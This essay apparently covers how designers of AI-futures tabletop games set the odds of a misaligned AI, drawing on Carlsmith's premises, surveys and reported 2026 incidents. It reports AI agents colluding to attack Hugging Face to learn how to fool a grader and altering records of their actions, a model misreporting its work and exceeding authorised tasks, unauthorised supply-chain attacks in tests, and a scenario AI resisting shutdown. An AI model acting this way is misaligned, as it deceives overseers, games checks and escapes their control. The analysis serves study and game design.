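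At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. They think training produces goals nobody chose, and that people won't get a second attempt after a mistake with an AI much smarter than they are. They don't say alignment is impossible in principle, but they think companies can't achieve it with present methods. A goal table built on this view has no aligned entry, and players can win only by stopping development.

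These are views about how difficult alignment is, but a goal table needs the odds that a particular AI is misaligned, which also depend on how hard its makers tried. Two designers could both start the game with a 30% chance that the AI is aligned, one because they think alignment is fairly easy but companies are careless, and the other because they think it is very hard and companies are doing their best. They would disagree about the odds as soon as a player moved a thousand engineers to alignment work, because that should help a lot if the first designer is right and very little if the second is.

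### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith made an early attempt to divide the question into parts and estimate the probability of each. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

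| Premise, for the years up to 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
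| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% but didn't revise the separate figures in the table.

The third premise concerns alignment difficulty. Carlsmith thought alignment could be hard because training selects systems that score well on measurable behaviour, without giving anyone direct control over their goals. But he also thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. Testing would reveal many problems unless the AI deceived its testers, and an AI would only do that if it cared about being deployed and had enough to gain. His 40% estimate reflects doubt about which of these considerations matters most.

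He asked readers not to put too much weight on the numbers. With low and high guesses for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He knew that a long chain of premises can push the total down, because people hesitate to give any one premise a very high probability. He regrouped the argument into three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

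### Why these estimates don't fit a goal table

A designer who wants a respectable number would be wrong to cite Carlsmith's 5% and make the AI misaligned on one face of a twenty-sided die, even if Carlsmith's estimate were exactly right.

His 5% allows for the possibility that nobody builds such an AI by 2070, but in the game somebody already has. Without the first two premises, the estimate rises to about 10%. That figure already accounts for the chance that people stop the AI in time, which the players are supposed to determine in a game. If the designer makes the AI misaligned in 10% of games and the players contain half of the misaligned AIs, only 5% of games end in catastrophe, because the designer has double-counted people's ability to respond.

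To leave the response to the players, the designer has to stop earlier in the chain of premises. The third and fourth premises together give a 26% chance that misaligned systems do more than a trillion dollars of damage, though this allows for some response to early warnings. It is also the chance that at least one of all the deployed systems causes such damage. Suppose there are 20 systems. If their chances are independent, 1.5% for each is enough to reach 26% overall. If all 20 share one flaw or none do, the chance for each is 26%. A game with a single AI could therefore use either 1.5% or 26%.

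Carlsmith's definition of alignment also differs from the one in a goal table. He counts an AI as aligned in practice if it never seeks power in unintended ways in the situations it actually encounters. By that definition, Adler's AI, which put its own survival first, would count as misaligned only if somebody in the game threatened to replace it. An AI that misled its graders but never sought power would still count as aligned. Carlsmith's date matters too, because he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, while the AI in the AI Futures Project's exercise arrives in 2027 or 2028.

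Surveys have similar problems and are sensitive to wording. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked some for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could lead to that outcome.

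Kokotajlo's forecast for Agent-3 does concern one system at one time, but a designer must still convert its overlapping figures into dice rolls, and the method makes a big difference. The designer can roll separately for each of the six kinds of goal and call the AI aligned if it has the specified or intended goals and none of the others. Another method is to scale down each forecaster's six figures until they add up to 100% and make one roll.

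| Chance of an aligned AI | Six separate rolls | One roll, figures scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 1.4% | 15% |
| Larsen | 0.4% | 14% |
| Lifland | 6.4% | 32% |

Neither method represents the forecast accurately. Rolling separately for each kind of goal implies that having one doesn't make an AI less likely to have another, although Kokotajlo presents several of the goals partly as alternatives to each other. The single roll rules out mixtures of goals, which all three forecasters expect. Both methods count every "other" goal as misaligned, but the AI that pursued true morality in Mowshowitz's session would have been classed as "other", and it served people well. A designer would do better to describe five or six complete AIs, including some with mixed goals, and estimate how likely each one is.

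More opinions wouldn't necessarily help. For fun, the forecasters also asked three chatbots, and the odds they gave for a goal of getting reward ranged from 20% to 60%. The forecasters advised readers not to take these answers seriously.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

Designers can also look at what AI systems have done. The most detailed case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test in which each AI agent had to break into a given program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened.

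*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. They didn't need the answers, because they had already worked out how to produce the hidden text for any task. They attacked mainly to learn how to fool an automated grader, which they believed would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a grader. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by the permitted route, and agents with impossible tasks usually started the cheating.

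Dividing 700 by 1,200 would not give a reliable 58% chance of misalignment for a goal table, because the investigators looked only at agents that used the message board, out of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Around 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model and the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol, so they count as only two draws for a table that assigns goals to models. The investigation's agreed scope also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and how the behaviour arose in training.

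The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough outside investigation would require running the models in similar situations and searching the training data to see how often similar incidents had occurred. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to sort through the records, and couldn't rule out that it misled them.

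The attack can still change a designer's odds, even though it doesn't give them a rate. In 2021, Carlsmith listed behaviour in early AI agents that should worry people, including breaking out of contained environments, gaining unauthorised access and tampering with the channel that delivers reward. The agents in the attack did or attempted all three. How much this should change anyone's mind depends on how likely such an attack would have been if alignment were easy.

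Two designers can agree about everything the agents did and still disagree about how likely it is that alignment is hard. Suppose both start with even odds that alignment is hard or easy, and both think an attack like this had a 90% chance of happening if it is hard. The first thinks that impossible tasks tempt almost any strongly trained agent to cheat, so the chance might be 60% even if alignment is easy. That designer's probability that alignment is hard should then rise from 50% to 60%. The second thinks the attack had only a 10% chance if alignment is easy, and should move to 90%.

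Carlsmith's argument also gives some reason for optimism. He put a 35% chance on his fourth premise being false, partly because he expected people to respond to early warnings. OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models until it is confident in additional safeguards. But Carlsmith thought warnings could stop for bad reasons. A more capable AI can better predict which misconduct people will catch, so a year without warnings might mean that training has improved or that the AI has become better at avoiding detection.

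The attack is more useful for deciding which kinds of misalignment to list. It supports including an AI that wants high scores, and it adds details that a designer might not have invented. The agents tried to alter records of their own actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, their written reasoning was about fooling the grader rather than people. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks so that other agents could learn about the grader.

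An AI that cared only about its own score wouldn't do that, although some of these agents believed they had already lost their chance of passing. One researcher noted that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. A designer could write the role like this: "Do honest work on tasks you can complete. If a task is impossible, fool whoever grades it, and help your copies do the same." This role is an if-else compromise in Kokotajlo's sense. The incident is consistent with it but doesn't prove it. To test this, somebody would have to give the same model only tasks it could solve.

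Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, changed her mind about the agents' aims during the work. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she wrote that she had expected to find that they were stealing answers. Compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is a judgement of how serious the attack was, not a probability. She also thought that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a hidden and lasting presence inside an AI company. That forecast is about ability, so it belongs in the rules for what the AI player can do.

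A reader of her post wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description, since the agents may just have been trying hard to complete their tasks. In a game, the choice of description would change the ending. An AI that only wants to pass its tests might have no further plans once the grading stops, while one that wants power would keep seeking it.

### Test results as odds

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking back. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks, and OpenAI's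 head of safety systems said it was hard to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles.

This suggests another entry for the table, an AI that pursues its user's task with too little regard for permission. Players would find it harder to recognise than a power-seeker because it would be working for them. The episode can't show how common such AIs are. OpenAI tested this model and held it back, which is evidence that tests sometimes catch misconduct, but a model that fooled its testers would have been released without such a report.

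Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives figures that look more like odds. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity work. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others rely on). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of runs. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

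The institute ran one model many times, so 29.2% is how often that model behaved in one particular way in one setting, not the share of AIs that are misaligned. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the model may have detected that it was in a simulation. The increase from one model to the next is also hard to interpret, because the figures count only completed attacks, and a less capable model may have tried and failed.

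Once the AI's goals are settled, a game could use such figures to set the pass rates for safety tests. An AI that misbehaves in 29.2% of trials has an 18% chance of passing five independent trials, and one that misbehaves in 6.3% has a 72% chance. Players could then learn that a short run of clean tests proves little.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions in July as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Like most published findings from 2026, this describes behavior. A goal table lists possible aims, and several of them could have produced the same behavior.

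### Odds chosen for practice

Designers can use odds they don't believe. Pilots train for engine failures in simulators far more often than engines fail, because they need the practice. For the same reason, an organiser may make the AI aligned in half of their games while thinking the true chance is 5% or 95%.

Even odds give players more varied experience. Someone who plays two sessions has a 50% chance of meeting one aligned and one misaligned AI, compared with 18% if each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. Even odds also stop players from doing well by treating every AI the same way. A player who distrusts every AI without looking at the evidence is right 90% of the time if 90% of the AIs are misaligned, but only half the time at even odds.

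Even odds are also good for comparing games that have an aligned AI with games that have a misaligned one. If there are *a* games of the first kind and *b* of the second, and endings vary about as much in both groups, the uncertainty of the comparison grows with 1/*a* + 1/*b*. For 20 games, this sum is 0.20 when the groups are equal and 0.56 when only two games have an aligned AI. The uneven split makes the comparison about as precise as one from seven evenly split games.

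This reasoning doesn't settle how to divide the odds within the misaligned half. A designer who runs 20 games with four misaligned entries would see each one two or three times, which is too few to compare them. It may be better to use two very different kinds of misaligned AI, such as one that seeks high scores and one that seeks power, and leave the rest for another series.

Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably think an even split gives players false hope, and Belrose and Pope would presumably think it frightens them needlessly. All four could still learn from how people treated each kind of AI and, as with quotas, weight the results by their own odds. Players are less likely to make that correction because they have just spent an afternoon in a game where the AI had an even chance of being aligned. The organiser can tell them afterwards that the odds were chosen for practice.

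### Stating the assumption

The AI Futures Project's scenario of competing AIs shows how a designer could state such a choice. It starts by listing its differences from *AI 2027*. The two main ones are that three American companies are close together in the race and that the misaligned Agent-4 resists shutdown. Smaller ones include a somewhat more competent US government, more persuasive AIs and slightly easier alignment. The timeline stays the same, because changing too many things at once would make it hard to tell what caused what.

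The scenario also specifies how much of its computing power each company devotes to safety by August 2027: 3% at OpenBrain, the leading company, 7% at its rival Elaris Labs and 9% at a third company, NeuroMorph. Elaris ends up with an aligned AI and OpenBrain doesn't. The author admits that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. He also says that he couldn't tell whether the deal that ends the crisis would hold, and that he explored the version where it does largely because it was easier to model.

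"Slightly easier" is still vague. It could mean that the same effort is more likely to work or that less effort is enough, and a reader can't work out how often Elaris would have failed. A game could easily be more exact. A card might read: "We assume that alignment is slightly easier than we expect. A company that uses 7% of its computing power for safety gets an aligned AI half the time, and one that uses 3% does so one time in ten." Players who disagreed would know which number to change.

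It also helps to say where the odds came from, because the games themselves can be one of the sources. Kokotajlo thought the scenario's rapid upheaval followed by a grand treaty felt too fast and too optimistic, but he took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in his team's exercises. However, the team wrote the assumptions of those exercises, and earlier exercises had informed *AI 2027*. If a treaty in a game makes its designers more hopeful and they raise the odds of a good outcome in the next version, the next players will probably see more good endings, which could look like independent confirmation.

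## When is the answer fixed, and when do the players learn it?

Two games can give an AI the same odds of being misaligned but pose different problems for players, depending on when the roll happens. The AI Futures Project's exercise rolls secretly at the start, so the AI's behavior can reveal the result. Intelligence Rising doesn't roll until the end, so players have no result to detect before then.

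Board games divide in much the same way. Skeleton Code Machine, a site about game design, describes traitor games as those in which traitors either start with hidden identities or receive them during play.

### What a clean test is worth

Suppose a company tests its AI before deploying it, and the test catches 60% of misaligned AIs and wrongly flags 10% of aligned ones. If a roll at the start of each game makes the AI misaligned half the time, about 100 AIs in 200 games are misaligned, and 40 of those pass the test. Of the 100 aligned AIs, 90 pass. So 40 of the 130 AIs that pass are misaligned, which means a pass lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to 31%. A flag raises it to 86%, since 60 of the 70 flagged AIs are misaligned.

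A second, independent test passes 16 of the remaining 40 misaligned AIs and 81 of the 90 aligned ones, which lowers to 16% the chance that an AI that passed is misaligned. A third would lower it to 8%.

Those gains depend on the tests being independent. If the second test has the same blind spot as the first and gives the same result for every AI, passing it leaves the chance of misalignment at 31%. The American labs that missed the power-seeking AI in "Optimal China" could have repeated their tests without learning anything more. A second test can even mislead players slightly. If it has the same blind spot but also flags a random tenth of the aligned AIs, 40 misaligned and 81 aligned AIs pass both tests, and the chance rises to 33%. A facilitator who rolls separately for each test is assuming independence, probably without having thought about it.

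None of these results means anything if the facilitator rolls for the AI's alignment afterwards at the original odds.

| What the company has seen | Chance of misalignment, roll at the start | Chance of misalignment, roll after the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 50% | 50% |
| One pass | 31% | 50% |
| Two independent passes | 16% | 50% |
| Two passes, same blind spot | 31% | 50% |
| One flag | 86% | 50% |

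The difference matters most to a careful company that deploys only after a clean test. With the roll at the start, it deploys in 130 of the 200 games and releases 40 misaligned AIs. With the roll at the end, the facilitator still has to announce a test result, and if the announced results are clean equally often, the company again deploys 130 times, but 65 of those AIs turn out to be misaligned. The company avoids some disasters only because it doesn't deploy in the other 70 games, and nobody at the table can see during play that it would have done as well by choosing those games at random.

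A facilitator who wants a late roll can fix this by letting the test results change the odds. The AI is misaligned 31% of the time after a clean test and 86% of the time after a flag. Over 200 games, that gives 40 misaligned AIs in the 130 clean games and 60 in the 70 flagged ones, the same as if the roll had come first. The facilitator has to record the test results and flag the AI in 35% of games.

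If the facilitator takes the shortcut of improving the odds after a clean test but leaving them alone after a flag, the number of misaligned AIs falls from 100 to 75. Testing then makes AIs safer on average, even though a test only observes them. Players who bought tests under this rule would think they were getting information, when they were getting something closer to better training.

The notebook doesn't help when somebody plays the AI, because that person needs an aim from the start. If the AI player cooperates sincerely because they have no other instruction, then draws "power" on the last turn, the group will think the player was deceiving them all along. That is a good reason to use late rolls only in games like Intelligence Rising, where nobody plays the AI.

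### Reading the AI wrongly

Players may misread the clues even when the answer is fixed from the start. In the clearest case, the aligned Western AI openly held back its abilities, and its own side thought it was misaligned until the AI player explained after the game. The story comes from an online comment by someone who seems to have heard it from others rather than played in the game.

The players' inference was weaker than it must have felt. An AI secretly working against its makers has a strong reason to hide that it is holding back, since saying so invites an inspection. If aligned AIs openly held back in 20% of games and misaligned ones in 10%, players who started at even odds should become less suspicious after the announcement and put the chance of misalignment at 33%. To end up at 80%, they would have to think a misaligned AI was four times as likely as an aligned one to make such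 an announcement. Some misaligned AIs do refuse openly, as in the game where all the AIs balked at building successors, so the players weren't being foolish.

An AI that decides for itself how much help to give is also a problem for a government in a race, so the players had reason to worry about control even if they were wrong about the AI's aims. An explanation from the AI during play might not have settled what those aims were, because a misaligned AI could have given the same one.

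Avin and colleagues reproduce the closing bulletin of a game in which the three presidents reached 2035 without learning whether the AGI was safe. The presidents had only informants' estimates, which ranged from 25% to 75%.

If the facilitator had already decided what the AGI was, such a spread could reflect different evidence. Someone who moves from 50% to 75% has seen something three times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one, and someone who moves from 50% to 25% has seen the reverse. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, a president who heard from both people would be back at 50%, but would have much better questions to ask. If the facilitator had not decided, the percentages were there for atmosphere, or perhaps as a hint about the odds of a roll that was never made. Either way, they came in the final state of the world, when the presidents had no turns left to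 investigate.

### A score for trust

A simulation can score what players believe about AI safety separately from the truth. Contrary Research's *United States Government*, the role sheet for the American team, gives the team four private scores. One is Alignment Confidence, the team's trust that deployed AI is safe, which starts at 50 out of 100 and depends on safety testing, openness from the labs and research into how models work inside. In Contrary Research's *Prometheus AI*, the safety-focused lab instead has a score called Alignment Quality, which starts at 75 and stands for "the actual safety of your deployed systems".

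Teams see only their own scores until the end, so the government can't look up the lab's scores. The lab can reassure the government, exaggerate or keep quiet, and the government may grow more confident while real safety falls. This is a good model of an official who depends on briefings from the companies.

The lab's position is less realistic. Its players see Alignment Quality on their own device, and after every round a mark such as +12 or −8 shows how it has changed. They may lie about how safe their AI is, but they can't be mistaken about it, and no real company can measure its AI's alignment that reliably. The game master could keep the true figure private and show the lab an estimate that is off by up to 20 points. The lab could then mislead the government without knowing it.

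The scoring also rewards trust, whether or not it is justified. The government's stated goal includes keeping deployed AI aligned, but its total counts confidence, and the highest total wins. Depending on how the AI game master updates the score, a government that accepts a reassuring report could do as well as one that checks it.

When all the scores are revealed at the end, comparing Alignment Confidence with Alignment Quality can mislead players about how wrong the government was, because Alignment Quality covers only Prometheus's systems, while Alignment Confidence covers deployed AI in general, including the leading lab's. A government with a confidence score of 40 may have been right to worry about a competitor's AI even if the lab's quality score was 85. A fair comparison would need an Alignment Quality score for every lab.

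### Traitors who appear halfway

Players can also receive an answer in the middle of a game. In the 2008 board game Battlestar Galactica, the players crew a spaceship fleeing from the Cylons, machines that can pass for human. According to Godwin's *Preview #3*, an article on the publisher's site, the loyalty deck has five to nine cards that identify the holder as not a Cylon and one to four that identify the holder as a Cylon. Each player gets at least one card at the start and another about halfway through. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Battlestar Galactica*, there may be no Cylon in the first half, but there is certainly one in the second.

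In a simplified version, five players share ten cards, two of which are Cylon cards, and each player gets one card at the start and one halfway through. There is a 22% chance that the first half has no traitor. Good conduct in the first half is evidence only about a player's first card, and even if the others could prove that card was loyal, there would still be a 22% chance that the second was not.

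The late card also changes how loyal players behave before it arrives. Godwin advises them to let some of the less damaging tests fail in the first half, in case they turn out to be Cylons later. Since loyal players may also sabotage tests, sabotage is weaker evidence that a player is a Cylon.

An AI futures game could copy the second deal by redrawing the AI's goals when a company trains a successor. That would fit *AI 2027*, where further training distorts Agent-4's goals. But an AI player who knows a redraw is coming might hedge as well, perhaps by leaving a security hole open in case the next set of goals calls for one. This would be a quirk of the game, since an aligned AI that foresaw a misaligned successor would warn people about it. The organiser can avoid the problem by giving the successor to a different player, or by judging the AI player in each half only by the goals they held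 at the time.

Battlestar Galactica also usefully keeps sabotage ambiguous. Players secretly contribute cards to a test, and two random cards from a separate deck are added. Two harmful cards may therefore be bad luck, but three prove that a Cylon is aboard. AI futures games often lack innocent accidents, so when a data centre fails, everyone suspects the AI. A facilitator could draw a few ordinary mishaps each turn, such as a software bug or a human spy, and tell the players the maximum number to expect.

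In Hasbro's *Betrayal at House on the Hill* (2021 rulebook), a game about exploring a haunted house, nobody is a traitor at first. A player who discovers certain rooms draws an omen card, then rolls six dice whose faces have 0, 1 or 2 dots. If the total is lower than the number of omens drawn so far, the haunt begins. The players then use a chart to find which of fifty scenarios to play, based on the latest omen and the room where it was drawn. The scenario usually names a traitor.

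If the three kinds of face are equally common, the third omen has a 4% chance of starting the haunt, the fifth has 23% and the seventh has 60%. The haunt has begun by the fifth omen in 35% of games and by the seventh in 84%. The last of the thirteen omens would always start it, because six dice can't total more than 12. The players bring the betrayal closer by exploring, which they have to do to get stronger. In an AI game, each major advance on the technology tree could count as an omen, and the roll would decide whether the newest AI is misaligned.

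No explorer can give anything away before the haunt, because none of them is a traitor yet. Players can still prepare. In several scenarios, the traitor is whoever has the highest strength or knowledge score, so a group that builds up one explorer far above the rest may be strengthening its future opponent. In an AI game with a late draw, players benefit from similar preparation, such as spreading computing power among several labs, agreeing on how to shut a system down, or keeping some services running without AI. With an early draw, they also benefit from spending on interrogation and audits.

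Under Hasbro's rules, the players also learn who the traitor is without learning the traitor's plans. The traitor leaves the room to read one booklet while the others read another, and afterwards both sides must say what they are doing but not why. Officials facing RAND's rogue agents are in a similar position, since they know the attacker but not its aims.

In a few haunts, players shuffle numbered tokens and deal them face down, and whoever gets number 1 is a hidden traitor. Any explorer may then attack any other, out of real or pretended suspicion, and everyone has to talk within earshot of the whole table. An AI game could do the same with a secret draw when a training run finishes. Everyone would know the turn on which the AI might have changed, so a sensible company would record its behavior before the run and look for differences afterwards. The company would also have to treat its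 old test results as results for a different AI.

### Players who arrive expecting betrayal

SF Encyclopedia notes that players of Battlestar Galactica have to assume that somebody is betraying them or will. The rules guarantee that they are right. In an AI futures game with even odds that the AI is misaligned, the same assumption is wrong half the time, but the game's theme may lead players to make it anyway.

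Some players will know the standard story about misaligned AI before the game starts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe raising awareness of catastrophic risk from AI as one of the two purposes of Intelligence Rising, and over their four years of games they saw participants arrive knowing more about the subject. Contrary Research's players can read about the scheming AI in the timeline before the first round.

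If players start out 90% sure that the AI is misaligned when the real odds are even, they should still be 80% sure after one clean result on the test described earlier in this section, 64% sure after two, and 44% sure after three. A player who started from the real odds would be at 8% after three. The suspicious players are reasoning soundly from a wrong starting estimate, and few games give them time for three good tests. They will probably lock up or switch off many AIs that would have served them well, and they may come away thinking that the AI was too clever to catch.

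Something like this may have happened to the aligned AI that held back, but nobody seems to have recorded what those players believed at the start.

Expecting danger doesn't always make players careful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the technology firms in their games stress safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it internally. No team accepted the facilitator's offer to wait before deploying. People may worry about AI in general, or about a rival's AI, while giving their own the benefit of the doubt. Intelligence Rising has no AI character for players to suspect, so their fears can show up only in treaties, safety research and decisions to delay.

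Organisers can reduce the effect of the theme by stating the odds on the first handout and saying that the AI is sometimes aligned. They could also ask each player to write down, before play, how likely the AI is to be misaligned. If the typical answer is 90% in a game with even odds, the organiser knows that much of the later suspicion existed before the game began. The AI player should see the answers too, so they can plan for not being believed.

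### Finding out with time left

Players who learn the truth during the game have to act on it. A company that finds out its best model is misaligned, as OpenBrain does in one ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, has to choose between keeping its lead and slowing down for safety. It also has to decide whether to tell the government and whether to warn rivals whose AIs were trained similarly. Players who learn only after the last turn that the AI was misaligned can discuss these choices, but they don't have to give up a lead they spent three hours building.

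Contrary Research gives the safety-focused lab a weakness called the "credibility trap". If the lab discovers something terrifying, it might crash the industry by going public, but if it stays silent it becomes the kind of company it used to criticise. To use this, a facilitator could tell only the lab that its newest model is misaligned and let the government find out from the lab, from a leak or not at all. The other teams would then be judging the lab's behaviour as well as the AI's.

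If the facilitator simply announces whether the AI is misaligned, the company's players get a certainty that a real company would rarely have. If they learn only that the AI failed a test, the chance of misalignment is 86%, so switching it off would be a mistake about one time in seven. They would have to defend that decision to their investors without knowing whether it was right.

Players also learn something when nothing is revealed. If a game reveals half of all misaligned AIs at the midpoint and never reveals aligned ones, hearing nothing at that point lowers the chance of misalignment from 50% to 33%. Experienced players will notice and relax. An organiser can prevent this by sometimes revealing that an AI is aligned, which also gives players rare practice in deciding how much power to hand to a system they have good reason to trust.

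Sometimes the AI player chooses when the others learn whether the AI is misaligned. In Battlestar Galactica, a Cylon can stop pretending, move to an enemy ship and attack the crew openly. A misaligned AI would have reason to do the same once it no longer needed anyone's trust. By then the other players may have no effective action left, and they learn little that they couldn't have learned after the game, although they will probably remember it better. An organiser who wants the players to be able to respond has to make sure they can find out while they still control some of the data centres.

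The debrief also lets the AI player explain plans that never worked out and point out the question that would have exposed them. In the debriefs that Avin and colleagues ran, participants judged how well their role had met its goals and said what had surprised them. The facilitators stressed to every group that the game assumes unusually fast progress. They could give a similar caution about the odds of misalignment.

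Players' memories are unreliable in a debrief because many of them, once they know the answer, will recall having suspected it. It would help if each player wrote down the chance of misalignment at the end of every turn, so the group could later see who moved in the right direction and after which event. This works only if the answer was already fixed when they wrote. If a facilitator rolls at the end, a player who wrote 20% and one who wrote 80% were both guessing at the odds of a roll. The facilitator can still say which rolls would have counted as safe, and each team can say whether it would have deployed if it had known.

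## How much does the rule decide how the games end?

In a debrief, players learn what their AI was, but not how the game would have gone with a different one. Mowshowitz's game in Berkeley in November 2024 ended well after the opening roll produced an AI with close to ideal values. He was confident that it would have ended badly with a misaligned one.

### Why one roll can matter so much

Mowshowitz, commenting on a summary by Jan Kulveit, who played the AIs in that game, wrote that players will all delegate to the AIs. The AIs only need to seem helpful and aligned, because anyone who refuses to delegate expects to lose to someone who doesn't. Only a collective agreement to hold back could prevent this. Mowshowitz came away thinking that the pull towards trusting the AIs was even stronger than he had realised.

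If players hand power to either kind of AI, the ending mostly depends on the AI's true alignment. Suppose a misaligned AI with power always brings a bad ending, an aligned one does so 5% of the time, and 30% of games where players keep power still end badly, through war or somebody else's AI. If players hand over power in 90% of games because they can't tell the two kinds apart, misaligned games end badly 93% of the time and aligned games about 8% of the time. If they hand over power in only 30% of games, the figures are 51% and 23%, so the alignment roll still matters, but much less.

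In the other game at the conference, a man named Anton played the AIs. Mowshowitz says Anton disagrees strongly with most people at such conferences. Someone with unusual views about AI may act out an instruction unusually, so the two games could have ended differently even if both groups had rolled the same goal.

Mowshowitz had also heard that the one time people with something like a national security background played, the game was rather hopeful in key ways, and he wanted to see whether that would happen again. Officials may well be better at this than conference-goers, but that group may also have rolled an aligned AI. If the table gives an aligned AI 30% of the time, two groups in a row will get one 9% of the time, so even a second hopeful game would be weak evidence about officials unless somebody recorded the rolls.

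### Misaligned AIs that held back

In one game, misaligned AIs refused to build successors they doubted they could control, which counts against the idea that a bad roll determines the ending. Someone involved in running tabletop exercises described this game in reply to David Manheim's *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*. Manheim argued that people should stop building more capable AI, or at least slow down, but will probably fail to coordinate. He hoped that AI systems might listen to the same argument.

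Mowshowitz had assumed that misaligned AIs would block any pause strict enough to work. The AIs in this game would presumably have welcomed one, at least for a while, because they feared the next generation of AI, which the human players had just as much reason to fear. Such a pause could give people time to discover what the AIs want, but it could also give the AIs time to solve alignment for themselves and build a successor that shares their goals.

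The person who told the story didn't say how the game ended. People may have lost control anyway, since an AI doesn't need a smarter successor to take over if everyone already depends on its advice, as everyone did in "Optimal China". So the game shows only that a misaligned draw doesn't always lead to a race towards superintelligence, not how often misaligned AIs would hold back.

The refusal depended on how hard the AI player thought alignment was. A designer who wants the roll to mean the same thing in every session should therefore write into the role how hard the AI thinks alignment is. Otherwise, the same entry in the goal table will cover two different kinds of game.

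### What the 43 games can show

Accounts of single games can't show how often each outcome occurs, so the natural place to look is the Intelligence Rising study, in which Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 games. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page mentions hundreds of simulations, but RAND's reports on the robot attack and the engineered virus cover only four and ten runs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count how many of their games ended well or how many had an unsafe AI. They describe frequencies in phrases such as "in most games" and "in quite a few games".

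Those phrases come from the facilitators' memories, with some help from notes. The team encouraged facilitators to fill out a form after each game, describing what happened and ranking how strongly eleven themes featured, such as treaties, military threats and espionage. For the study, each of the three facilitators read the forms from his own games and wrote down answers to three broad questions. The three then sorted all the answers into groups together.

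Forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games, so even an exact count from them could be far from the true share. Suppose nine of the 17 forms described an attack by the team in second place. The true share would be 21% if no such attack happened in the other 26 games and 81% if one happened in all of them. The real figure would probably be nearer the middle, but facilitators may have been more likely to write up the dramatic games.

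Having only three facilitators also limits how much we can learn from the 43 games. If each had run a third of the games, and a tenth of the variation between games came from who ran them, the 43 games would be about as informative as 18 games run by 18 different people. The three also shared lessons with each other, so one person's mistaken idea about AI could end up in everyone's rulings.

Many of the study's findings concern what players did before anyone rolled for safety. Readers who disagree with the safety odds have much less reason to doubt these findings than the ones about how games ended.

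| What the facilitators report | What produced it |
|---|---|
| No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns | The players, before the roll |
| Firms leave safety work until late or try to get governments to pay for it | The players |
| The US government and American firms form one bloc, China and its firms another | The players, without instructions to do so |
| When teams agree a treaty, at least one usually defects | The players, though the facilitator says how easy defection is |
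| The team in second place attacks the leader | The players, under rules that let one team win |
| Stopping before AGI often leads to a better ending | Partly the players, partly the safety ruling |
| War never improves the ending | Mostly the facilitator's rulings |
| Good endings almost always need coordination | Mostly the facilitator's rulings |
| If several teams deploy and any system is unsafe, the story ends badly | The rule itself |

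The findings near the top still depend on the rest of the game. Teams can win by meeting certain conditions, so a player who has spent four hours trying to win has a reason to deploy that a real chief executive may not have. The findings also depend on what players think the safety odds are, because a team that expects to roll well will see little point in waiting. But a reader who thinks the facilitators set the odds too high or too low can still accept the observation that players raced.

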